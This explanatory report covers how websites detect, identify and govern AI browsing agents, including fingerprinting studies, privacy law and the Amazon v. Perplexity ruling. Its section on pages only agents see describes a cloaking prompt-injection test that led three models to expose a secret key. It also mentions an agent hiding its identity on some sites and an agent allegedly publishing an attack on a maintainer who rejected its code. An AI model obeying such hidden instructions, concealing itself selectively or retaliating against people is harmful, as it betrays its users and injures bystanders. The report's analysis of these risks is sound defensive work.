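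Lee and Becker want a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less". On a page with ads, Cloudflare's default can do the reverse by blocking an agent that Cloudflare can identify by name while admitting one that passes for a person.

Crawlers have more to gain from openness. In August, Cloudflare began blocking crawlers that are not transparent about their purpose from sites that disallow AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Cloudflare also added an "Accountable" designation, part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and still appear in search (Cloudflare, 2026, *Have it both ways*).

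In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced that a site can set a separate rule for each of the most popular agents, for example admitting ChatGPT's and refusing Muse. Customers of Cloudflare's account-protection service can also see which assistant logged in to which account, so they can act against one abuser without blocking everyone who uses the same assistant. But this works only for agents that declare themselves or are otherwise recognised. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the others "appear as ordinary traffic."

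In Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Bryan Becker also argues that blocking will stop working once agents make up most traffic, and proposes open standards that would let a site hold an agent's user to account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, observes that the post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when agents will become the majority. Browsing agents were still well under 1% of the traffic security firms counted this autumn, so most sites would probably lose little by blocking them for now.

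Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek wrote software to verify signatures from ChatGPT's agent and compared its results with Cloudflare's. Small mistakes, such as including the search terms in a page's path, made genuine signatures fail verification. Most sites can avoid this work by using one of the four protection services that OpenAI lists as checking its signatures automatically. Digital Matters, which advises nonprofits, sees no reason for most nonprofits to block shopping agents on public pages, but tells them to test whether an agent can complete a donation.

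A site can also charge for access. Cloudflare began testing payments from crawlers in July 2025 and announced wallets for agents in August 2026, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026). Identity is optional in the new system, so an agent might pay for access without saying who runs it.

However, a publisher that charges for each visit may be paid only once for a page that is used to answer many people. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app all answered one user's question from a copy of a page they had fetched for another. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan that could avoid this by paying publishers when their content shapes an answer.

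The last option is a separate entrance for agents, such as the WhenIsBins API. This suits a site that provides facts and doesn't depend on ads, but a shop that earns money from product placement has less reason to build one.

### When honesty pays

An agent's maker has to decide whether the agent should declare itself, often without knowing how each site will respond. Suppose a completed visit is worth $1 to the maker, and that sites catch 20% of undeclared agents and turn them away but impose no other penalty. The table shows the average value of a visit.

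| | Site welcomes declared agents | Site blocks declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declares | $1.00 | $0 |
| Agent doesn't declare | $0.80 | $0.80 |

If half of all sites welcome declared agents, an agent that declares itself earns its maker an average of 50 cents a visit, while one that hides earns 80 cents. The maker earns more from declaring only if more than 80% of sites welcome declared agents.

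Better detection lowers that threshold. If sites catch 60% of undeclared agents, hiding earns 40 cents on average, and declaring earns more once over 40% of sites accept declared agents.

A penalty lowers it further. If sites catch a share d of undeclared agents, and each one caught costs its maker a further F dollars, hiding earns (1 − d) − dF on average. Declaring earns w, the share of sites that welcome declared agents. So honesty pays when

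w > 1 − d(1 + F)

| Undeclared agents caught | Welcoming sites needed, no penalty | With a $1 penalty | With a $10 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | None |
| 60% | 40% | None | None |

If a site blocks agents that declare themselves, and the only consequence of being caught undeclared is also a block, an agent loses nothing there by hiding. Detection alone therefore encourages agents to identify themselves only if some sites admit declared agents. A large enough additional penalty can make hiding a bad choice even if no site admits them.

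A law requiring agents to identify themselves could penalize those that don't, and private companies can penalize them too. Perplexity lost its verified status with Cloudflare after the 2025 accusation, and Lee and Becker call the prospect of losing such status "a deterrent with teeth".

In the model, an agent behaves the same way everywhere, but a real agent could declare itself where that helps and hide elsewhere. Muse came close to this when it gave its name to an API that requested it but browsed the same site without identifying itself. If many agents do this, persuading more sites to treat declared agents well will increase declared visits to those sites, but only a penalty for hiding would stop agents from hiding on other sites.

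Sites must also choose whether to allow or block agents. An agent may bring a shop an order, but a site funded by advertising mostly loses from agent visits. Blocking can still hurt publishers. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* cites Zhao and Berman, who found lower traffic at large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers than at those that did not. This finding may not apply to browsing agents, because crawlers can bring readers back to a site through search results.

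At present, a local agent has little to gain by declaring itself on an ad-supported page behind Cloudflare's new defaults. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls let 13 of 16 agent set-ups through, so the chance of getting caught seems low. A cloud agent trying to reach checkout pages has more reason to declare itself, because sites can spot it more easily and its maker may want an exemption from CAPTCHAs.

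### Measuring how declared agents fare

The simplest way to test how a site treats agents that identify themselves is to request the same page under different user-agent names. The website-checking tool squirrelscan requests pages as an ordinary browser, as GPTBot and as Claude-User. squirrelscan's *Blocking AI agents at the edge* explains that a site may allow an AI bot in robots.txt but still send it an error page or a challenge that browsers don't receive. The owner may have meant to block only training crawlers.

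This kind of test can make it look as if sites treat declared agents worse than they do. A site that checks whether requests using the name Claude-User come from Anthropic's published addresses would reject squirrelscan's imitation and admit the real fetcher.

The operators could get a more reliable answer from their own traffic. Meta and Google each sign only some of their agents' requests. If they chose at random which tasks to sign, they could compare how often signed and unsigned tasks succeed. The comparison would mislead if they instead signed, for instance, only visits to sites already known to accept signatures.

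An independent team could work with an operator to send the same agent to each site twice, once declaring itself as an agent and once not, in random order. Both visits would use the same task and type of machine, and the team would record whether the agent finished, how many challenges it met and what price it saw. To detect a fall in completed tasks from 80% to 75%, the team would need roughly 2,200 sites if each received only one visit (1,100 declared and 1,100 undeclared), and probably fewer if each received both. The team should report pages with ads separately and repeat the test as more agents declare themselves, because sites that allow a handful of declared agents might not allow thousands.

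## What identification reveals about users

A site that recognises an agent learns at least that the person who sent it uses one, and it may treat that person differently as a result. The scripts and codes that sites use to recognise agents can also help companies track people from one visit to the next. A hostile site that recognises an agent can show it a page that the user never sees.

The danger to users depends on who is watching. A shop usually knows its logged-in customers already. A tracking company may see the same person on thousands of sites. An attacker may need only one visit.

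### Customers who use agents

Cloudflare's tools let a shop stop one abuser without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, but they also show the shop which customers use which agents. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) explains that a fraud analyst can filter accounts by how many agents each has used. If a customer has shopped through ChatGPT for months and an unfamiliar agent logs in, somebody may have stolen the password.

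A shop could use the same list for other purposes, such as withholding discounts from customers whose agents skip the advertisements. The list also doesn't distinguish a disabled customer who depends on an agent from someone who uses one to save time.

To act on a single account, the shop uses a code that Cloudflare calls a hashed User ID. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare calculates it from the username a customer types at login. The same username always produces the same code on that site, so the shop can see which countries and browsers an account logs in from and block the account if necessary.

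Different sites can't link customers by comparing these codes. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes each code as unique to the site's "zone", which usually means its domain. A customer who logs in as ana@example.com might have the code 7f3a at a shop and c91e at a newspaper. But the two businesses could still link Ana's accounts by comparing her email address, which both already have.

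Cloudflare itself could in principle work out that 7f3a and c91e are the same person, because it processes logins for many sites and has to see the username, at least briefly, to calculate the code. Lee writes that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username as part of this service. Ana therefore depends on Cloudflare keeping to that practice, whereas a blind signature would make the link mathematically impossible to recover. The site's owner, rather than Ana, chooses whether to use the feature.

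### Identifying the model

A website usually can't see which language model an agent uses, but it may be able to infer the model from the agent's behaviour. *Known By Their Actions*, by Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues at Oxford and the Institute for Decentralized AI, is the main study of this.

The researchers gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks. In 600 of them, the model had to answer a question by browsing Wikipedia, and in the other 450 it had to find a product on Amazon that matched a description. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots of the page. A script recorded and timed each click, key press, scroll and page change. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the model from 41 features of these recordings, without using the IP address or any browser traits.

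The study's headline F1 score of 0.96 is for one model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. The average F1 score across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks. Guessing would score about 0.07. Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to recognise than most, at 0.66 to 0.75.

The models differed mainly in their timing. Some, for instance, waited longer before their first action or varied more in how long they paused between clicks. These differences take a while to observe. Average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a site would learn little from an agent that opened one page and left.

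The classifier also needed training data that closely resembled the visits it had to classify. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by changing the harness, the task and the website. The harness tests used six models, so random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Training data | Test data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
| One harness | A different harness | 0.10–0.21 |
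| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |
| One set of tasks on a site | Another set on the same site | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets of tasks on a site | Either set | 0.71–0.81 |
| Wikipedia or Amazon | The other site | 0.26–0.30 |

The second harness was Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on only one harness was useless on the other. To identify models, a site owner would therefore have to record sessions from every popular harness, ideally on their own site.

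That doesn't take much time or money. The researchers spent about three days collecting their main data and $2,890 on the models they accessed through other companies' services. Training the classifier then took about three seconds.

The classifier has more difficulty recognising a model that was missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the other 13, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. But Seed 2.0 Lite, which was the easiest to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets. A site that had not updated its classifier would often mistake a new model for an old one.

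Changing how an agent behaves can make its model harder to identify, but only until someone retrains the classifier on the new behaviour. Adding random delays between actions lowered F1 sharply. After retraining on delayed sessions, the classifier largely recovered by relying more on where the agent clicked and which kinds of keys it pressed. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure cut F1 from 0.92 to 0.44 in a test with four models, but retraining raised it to 0.96.

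The experiment included no human visitors and assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent. It also did not measure how much of a model's timing comes from the machines it runs on. For three open models, the classifier still worked when the researchers ran them with different software (F1 of 0.83 to 0.84). But they did not vary the hardware or its location, and a company could change either without announcing it.

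For many commercial agents, recognising the product is enough to tell which company's model it uses. Claude for Chrome, for example, runs on Claude. Identifying the model reveals most when the user can choose it, as with Browser Use, or when an attacker cares about the exact version.

### Pages that only agents see

A hostile site that recognises an agent could show it a different page from the one people see, a technique web developers call cloaking. Phishing sites already use cloaking to show a harmless page to security companies' crawlers and a fake login page to people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could use it against agents, by showing people an ordinary page and agents one with hidden instructions.

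The hypothetical hotel that hid a request for a suite on its page could show that text only to agents. Neither the guest nor an inspector using an ordinary browser would then see anything wrong.

Zychlinski tested the idea on a small internal website with Cursor, a programming tool whose agent works on the user's computer. People who opened the site saw a software manual, while agents got a page with instructions to prove their identity using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models tested.

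This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model was tested on the page. Programmers often do have to supply a key when following a software manual, so the request may have seemed more natural than it would in an online shop. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to refuse.

Knowing the model could make such attacks more effective, because models are vulnerable to different attacks. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose instructions known to work on the visiting model and show everyone else a normal page. A site could also give an expensive model confusing pages that make it reason for longer, which would raise the cost for whoever pays for it. But the researchers didn't test whether identifying the model made any attack more successful. In Zychlinski's test,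 one page worked on models from three companies, so an attacker may often need to know only that the visitor is an agent.

There is little evidence about how common such pages are. Zychlinski describes no attack outside the experiment and suggests large-scale crawling to find out whether any such pages are already online. The closest established practice is a defense against scraping. Kang and colleagues note that some websites serve misleading content to bots they detect. A user whose agent received that content could get a wrong answer even if nobody meant to harm the user.

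A shop could also charge agents and people different prices, perhaps because it expects agents to compare more sellers. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) says earlier research has linked web tracking to price discrimination among people, but that doesn't show that shops treat agents this way. The main fingerprinting experiments don't show it either, because they recorded what agents did but not the prices they were offered.

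An agent that identifies itself to every site also exposes itself to hostile ones. A signature from chatgpt.com, for example, reveals to an attacker exactly which product is visiting. Zychlinski notes that such public declarations make agents easier to detect, and recommends that agents vary their browser traits to blend in with people. But that would defeat the purpose of disclosure, since honest shops would also be unable to recognise the agents.

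An agent could compromise by browsing unfamiliar sites without a label and identifying itself only when it logs in or pays. This would keep its identity from many hostile sites that it only browses, but it would not satisfy publishers, who want to know when agents visit pages with advertisements.

Hiding is a weak defence because a site can often recognise an undeclared agent by its behaviour. Making agents safer when they read a hostile page would help more. One design that Zychlinski recommends uses two models. The first reads the web page but has few powers. It passes only structured facts, such as a product's name and price, to the second model, which decides what to do. Hidden instructions would then be less likely to reach the model that can spend money.

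Outside auditors can also look for cloaking by opening the same page once as an agent and once as a person, then comparing the two versions. If a site tailored its page to one model, an auditor using a different model could miss the cloaking, so the test would have to include every popular model.

### Scripts that record everyone

Site operators can't tell which visitors are agents without examining them, so they have to run their detection scripts on people as well. On most sites, nearly all the recordings would be of people.

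These recordings can be personal. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that used typing rhythm and mouse movement to tell people apart. A shop that kept detailed recordings to catch agents would therefore have data that might help it recognise a customer who had logged out or deleted the shop's cookies. It could avoid much of this risk by keeping only the verdict, "agent" or "person", and deleting the recording within minutes.

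The list of sites a person visits is often distinctive enough to track them across different sites, even without keystroke data. *Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace* used two weeks of data from about 52,000 Firefox users and found 48,919 distinct browsing profiles, of which 99% were unique. The researchers could re-identify more than 80% of people who had visited at least 150 different domains.

Crichton and colleagues studied how quickly this happens, using two years of browsing data from an average of 150,000 people a day. They imagined a tracker that follows someone until that person deletes a cookie or gets a new IP address. The tracker then tries to match the person's old history, stored under one label, with new visits recorded under another.

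People lost an average of 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of new browsing, and 90% within ten minutes. A minute is still not enough to identify most people. If a tracker starts with 100,000 possible people and eliminates 85% of them, 15,000 remain. After ten minutes, there would still be 10,000. With 10 to 15 days of new browsing, the tracker found the right person in 71.5% of cases.

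Partial matches still matter because a tracker can combine them with other clues. Crichton and colleagues estimate that browsing habits and browser fingerprints together could match users with an F1 score of 0.869 among 100,000 people. This figure is theoretical, since they calculated it by combining their results with another study's.

A single shop can't do this with its own records, because it sees only visits to its own pages. Whoever uses the method must be able to watch a person on many sites, as can an advertising network, an internet provider or a security company that serves a large part of the web.

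Both studies used data from people, so it isn't clear how much an agent's browsing would reveal about its user. A local agent shares its user's cookies and IP address, so a tracker would probably add the agent's visits to the user's existing profile. If the agent chooses which shops to search, some of those visits reflect the model's tendencies instead of the user's habits and could make the profile less accurate. But the item it searched for, such as a medicine, would still reveal something about the user.

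### What the network can see

Some observers can learn about an agent's user without seeing the web page. The instructions a user sends to a cloud agent pass through the user's Wi-Fi network and internet provider. Encryption hides the content of these messages, but not their size or timing.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the timing and volume of an agent's traffic can reveal. Ordinary chat produces a fairly even flow of data. Generating an image produces a wait and then a large burst. A web search produces one burst while the agent retrieves pages and another while it writes a summary.

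AgentPrint, a system built to recognise such patterns, divides each recording into short slices of time and counts the packets and the amount of data in each. A classifier trained on these counts told five kinds of activity apart with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents somebody was using with an F1 of 0.866. These were mostly assistants built for a particular job, such as searching medical literature or writing code, unlike the general browsing agents in the rest of this report.

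AgentPrint then used the mix of agents to guess the person's occupation. For example, a doctor is more likely than a programmer to use an assistant for diagnosing diseases. AgentPrint sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a guess as correct if the right group was among the top three. Picking three groups at random would succeed about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally common.

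| Users | Number | Right group in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in jobs where language models are more useful | 3,306 | 73.9% |
| Simulated, in all jobs | 5,538 | 58.9% |
| Real | 49 | 69.1% |

The simulated users came from a database of occupational tasks, so their behaviour may be tidier than real workers' behaviour. The test with real people was small, so the true figure could be more than ten points higher or lower. It also relied on which agents the participants preferred to use, which is an easier test than watching them work on a busy home network for months.

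The guesses improved as the system observed a person using more agents. Someone who relies on one general agent for everything would therefore be harder to profile this way, although an observer might still recognise particular activities. Agent providers could hide the patterns by adding dummy data or sending messages in batches, but Zhang and colleagues note that this slows the service or uses more bandwidth.

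AgentPrint's observer sits between the user and the agent's provider, so the agent leaks just as much whether or not it identifies itself to websites. AgentPrint matters here mainly because people may assume that a cloud agent keeps their browsing private from their employer or internet provider.

### Data-protection law

European law regulates both the collection of fingerprints and their later use. The ePrivacy Directive, often known as the cookie law, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. In guidelines finalised in October 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, made clear that the rule covers fingerprinting as well as cookies.

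A shop could argue that it must check for stolen accounts to offer a safe login. It would have a harder time arguing that it must identify a visitor's language model or record the keystrokes of everyone who views a product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new exceptions to the consent rule, including one for keeping a service secure.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a site holds information about an identifiable person. It still applies if the site replaces the person's name with a code but can link the code back to them. A shop can usually do this with a hashed User ID, because it runs the user's account. So the list of agents that Ana has used is probably her personal data, and she can ask the shop for a copy.

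Under the GDPR, fraud prevention is a legitimate reason to use personal data, but a company can't then reuse the data for anything it likes. A shop that recorded Ana's agents to protect her account would need a separate justification for using that record to set her prices.

California's privacy law also treats persistent device identifiers as personal information, including those that only probably identify a device. But it generally lets businesses collect this information after giving notice, and gives people the right to refuse its sale or its sharing for targeted advertising.

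Agents make these rules harder to apply. A cloud agent's browser runs on the provider's server, so a site that reads its fonts and screen size may not be reading the user's device. If an agent clicks "accept all" on a cookie banner to reach a product page, its user has never seen the question and can hardly be said to have made an informed choice. Crichton and colleagues cite studies showing that cookie banners already mostly fail to get meaningful consent from people.

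### A cloud agent as a disguise

A cloud agent can also make its user harder to identify, because it replaces most of the user's browser traits with its provider's.

| What a shop can observe | The user's own browser | Local agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The user's | The user's | Usually the provider's |
| Screen, fonts and processor | The user's | Mostly the user's | The provider's |
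| Cookies from earlier visits | Yes | Yes | Not on a first visit |
| Typing and mouse movement | The user's | The agent's, unless the user takes over | The agent's, unless the user takes over |
| Account | If logged in | If logged in | If logged in |

The more distinctive an agent's fingerprint is as a product, the less it may reveal about the individual user. ChatGPT Agent's unusual processor count and single font make the product easy to recognise, but if every user's copy looks the same, they don't show which customer is using it. That customer could be any of the product's users, and a popular agent could have millions.

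Cloudflare's complaint that intermediaries "strip user visibility" offers some support for this. Rijo summarises the company's argument as saying that the website sees the agent but never the person. Cloudflare considers this a problem because fraud checks and advertising depend on knowing something about the visitor. A user who only wants to compare prices in private might see it as an advantage.

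An agent can hide its user among the provider's other users, but only until the user logs in. If the provider keeps a separate virtual machine for each user and leaves its cookies in place, sites can recognise that machine when it returns. Users of a small provider have fewer others to hide among. A request for a rare medicine to be delivered to a particular village may also identify someone without any technical traits.

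A person who switches from a personal browser to a cloud agent may hide from hundreds of shops and trackers, but they have to trust the agent's provider, which gets a record of every page the agent opens for them. VPN users also have to trust one company, but a VPN usually can't read encrypted pages, whereas an agent has to read them to do its job.

For people who don't log in, a cloud agent that tells sites which product it is may well be more private than their own browser. A local agent offers much less protection, because a site that recognises it adds that fact to the data it already has about the user.

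The advantage may not last. According to Rijo, Cloudflare wants websites to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the person behind an agent as if that person had visited directly. The company has announced a coalition to develop standards for this and has set out four levels of user identity. AiSeek reports that passing on information about users in a way that respects privacy is still a goal for Cloudflare. If the standard lets an agent prove that its user is within a limit without naming them, the agent could still mostly disguise its user. If it gives each user a lasting identifier that works on every site, people would be easier to track through an agent than through a browser whose cookies they can delete.

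## Does accountability require tracing an agent to a person or company?

If every agent carried a lasting identifier for its user, sites could more easily hold people to account, but also track them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much tracing is needed to hold someone accountable. For many kinds of harm, it is enough to find the company that runs the agent, and for small ones a refund is enough. Even complete tracing only establishes whose agent did something, so somebody still has to decide who is to blame.

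In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, nobody disputed that Comet was Perplexity's product or that it shopped from customers' own accounts, yet two courts disagreed about who, under the law, had accessed Amazon's computers.

### The case so far

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to keep Comet's assistant out of its store while the case continued. Judge Smith's opinion for the appeals court places Perplexity's choice of user-agent string "at the core of the dispute". Perplexity declined to send a string showing that a customer had switched on an AI agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that such a string would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

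On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction, after indicating at a hearing that it was a close call. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that its customers' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The CFAA also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney found that Amazon had easily met this threshold, partly because of the hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. On that view, hiding an agent can help create the required loss, because finding the agent costs money.

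The order never took effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. Chesney delayed it for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and the appeal court suspended it before its 17 March start date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeal court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing among other things that the judges should have deferred to the lower court's findings of fact.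 The court refused a rehearing on 10 September.

None of these rulings was a final judgment. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin says relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

### Why the user "accesses" Amazon

The appeal turned on one word of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith's argument runs as follows:

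1. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation. The assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one accessing Amazon.
2. Perplexity is an organisation, so it could be liable if it used the assistant to access Amazon.
3. The Supreme Court has defined access, in a 2021 case called *Van Buren*, as entering a computer system or part of one.
4. Only the browser on the customer's machine exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that machine and send instructions back to it, which by itself doesn't amount to entering Amazon's system.
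5. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

Amazon had relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts and, with its users' permission, caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon argued that Comet followed the same pattern. Smith replied that the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it was authorised to do so.

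*BrandTotal*, the precedent Perplexity preferred, did not fit much better. It involved a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, whereas Comet's assistant moves around the site.

The judges had no close precedent, so they applied the rule that courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that if Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, prosecutors could accuse customers who asked Comet to shop there of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

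Because the judges found no access by Perplexity, they never had to decide whether it had authorisation. Comet's failure to declare itself started the dispute but didn't affect the outcome. The judges didn't approve of undeclared agents, and they would presumably have ruled the same way if Comet had announced itself on every page and ignored Amazon's refusal.

### What the court left open

Smith stresses that the opinion does not create a general legal regime for AI agents. It leaves several matters undecided:

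- **Greater control by the company.** On different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. A cloud agent is an obvious candidate, since its browser runs on the provider's machines and contacts the shop directly.
- **Tort claims.** A tort is a civil wrong, such as interfering with someone's property or business. The court did not say whether Perplexity could escape liability of this kind for what the assistant does.
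- **Terms of service.** Amazon may still regulate its customers' use of agents by contract.
- **The cost of detection.** The court did not decide whether Amazon's spending on finding and blocking Comet counts as a loss under the CFAA.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, supports the appeal court's ruling. McCarthy had called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and credits the appeal court with addressing the new element, that the software acts on its users' instructions. EFF also says the ruling is right on both the law and the technology.

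Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, is more doubtful. He commented under the post that software providers will become the legally responsible party if they cross "some undefined and currently invisible line". Courts will have to examine what each provider does for its users, which is expensive and likely to produce inconsistent results.

Goldman compares Amazon's dispute with Perplexity to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. RMG also seems to have relayed the brokers' requests through many IP addresses to keep Ticketmaster from blocking them. If only the person who gives the instruction is acting, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead of RMG. Goldman doesn't think the answer is obvious, and also raises the opposite possibility, that Amazon should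 beat Perplexity on another legal theory.

If customers are the ones accessing Amazon, the ruling also makes them the natural people for Amazon to pursue, although they know far less than Perplexity about what the assistant does on a page. Under Wu's proposal, which depends on whose task the agent is carrying out, a provider could be held responsible when it uses a visit for its own purposes. But the proposal would not help much when an agent acting only for the customer makes a mistake.

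### What each kind of identifier can reach

A court can resolve such questions only with evidence of who was involved. The table compares four sources of evidence at the five levels of identity. An account identifier here means a login cookie or a code that stands for the account, and a delegation token is a signed record of a user's permission.

| Level | Fingerprint | Web Bot Auth signature | Account identifier | Delegation token |
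|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Often | Yes, if the operator uses a separate key for each product | No | Yes, if it names the agent |
| Model | Sometimes, after training on the same harness and site | No | No | Only if the operator includes it |
| Operator | By inference from the product, which fails for open-source agents | Yes, as a web domain | No | Yes, if it names the operator |
| User account | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it refers to the account |
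| Person | Not alone, though it can help link visits | No | Through account records, if they are genuine | Through whoever checked the user's identity |

A fingerprint is the only one of the four that works without the agent's cooperation, and the only one that is a guess. A detector that is right 95% of the time may be accurate enough to trigger an extra question at checkout, but its result is poor evidence for making a particular company pay damages.

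Shops have managed so far without agent IDs because they can go to the account holder when something goes wrong with an order, whether a person or an agent placed it. This fails where accounts are free and nobody checks the details, as on many forums and code-sharing sites.

### How a delegation token works

The delegation scheme from South and colleagues builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons. It uses three tokens:

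1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token for the user.
2. An agent-ID token describes the agent, including which system it is and who is responsible for it.
3. The user approves a delegation token, which refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do, and expires at a set time.

An invented and much simplified delegation token for buying a kettle might contain:

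```
user:      u-5521, as known to login.example
agent:     shopper, run by agent.example
site:      shop.example
may do:    search, add to basket, pay
limit:     one electric kettle, at most $40
expires:   18:00 UTC, 1 December 2026
```

The agent presents the token when it places an order. The shop checks the signature and expiry time, compares the order with the limits, and refuses if the kettle costs $65. It can do this without learning who u-5521 is, although it will need a delivery address.

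The record of a purchase is split among several parties. The identity provider can connect u-5521 to a customer, the operator has the customer's original instruction and a log of what the agent did, and the shop has the token and the order. An investigator needs all of these to reconstruct the purchase, so each party has to keep its part for as long as somebody might complain. Perplexity says it deletes what Comet sends to its servers within 30 days, so if a customer complains after six weeks, the explanation for the agent's choice could be gone even if the shop still has the token. Splitting the record helps privacy, because the shop can't reconstruct the whole purchase by itself.

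Later designs record more about individual purchases. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the finished basket, with its items and price, while a user who will be away signs the conditions for the purchase in advance. A signed basket is much better evidence that the user approved the purchase, but it may also shift the blame for an agent's error to a person who clicked "approve" without reading.

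Agents can also hand work to other agents. *RFC 8693*, an IETF standard from 2020, already allows a token to name a user, the software acting for that user, and any earlier software in the chain. The earlier entries are informational only, so a site decides what to allow based on the user and the software currently acting.

A valid token still doesn't prove that the agent did what its user meant. If a prompt injection steers the agent to an overpriced kettle for $39, the purchase stays within the limit and the shop has no reason to refuse it. The token also can't identify anyone more reliably than the identity provider did when it opened the account.

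### An agent buys the wrong kettle

Suppose Ana sends a local agent to buy an electric kettle for under $40. It orders a $38 stovetop kettle, and Ana finds out when the parcel arrives.

| Who | What they can learn without a token | What a token adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | What was ordered, and perhaps the agent's history of the task | A copy of the limits she approved |
| Shop | The account, the address, the payment and the pages it sent | That an agent placed the order, who runs it, and what it was allowed to buy |
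| Operator | Ana's instruction, the page contents it received and the model's commands, while it keeps them | Signed proof of her permission |
| Court | Whatever the others still have, if it orders them to disclose it | A record that nobody can alter without breaking the signature |

Without a token, the shop may think Ana chose badly. If a token limited the agent to electric kettles, the shop can see that it sold the agent a stovetop kettle through its own page. It could have refused the order if its software had compared the token's limit with the product description.

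But Ana's loss could have at least four causes. She may have typed "kettle" and forgotten to write "electric". The model may have misread a correct page. The shop may have listed the kettle in the wrong category, or a seller may have hidden an instruction in the product description. The account, agent and operator are the same in each case, but who should bear the loss differs. Ana should probably bear it if her instruction was vague, and the operator if the model misread the page. If the page was mislabelled or contained a hidden instruction, whoever wrote it is at fault.

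Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. Ana would therefore find it hard to argue that there was no sale just because her agent made it. She could separately seek to recover the $38 from the operator, though its terms of service may well try to rule that out.

In practice, the customer would return the kettle under an ordinary returns policy. That settles the dispute for the price of postage, without tracing anything beyond the order number. A $38 purchase rarely justifies examining a model's logs, so reversible transactions probably help most customers more than better identification would.

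### When an agent targets a stranger

Ana has a contract with the shop and an agreement with the operator. A stranger harassed by an agent usually has neither, and can't undo the harassment the way a customer can return a purchase.

In February 2026 an AI agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project wasn't accepting contributions from AI agents. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day.

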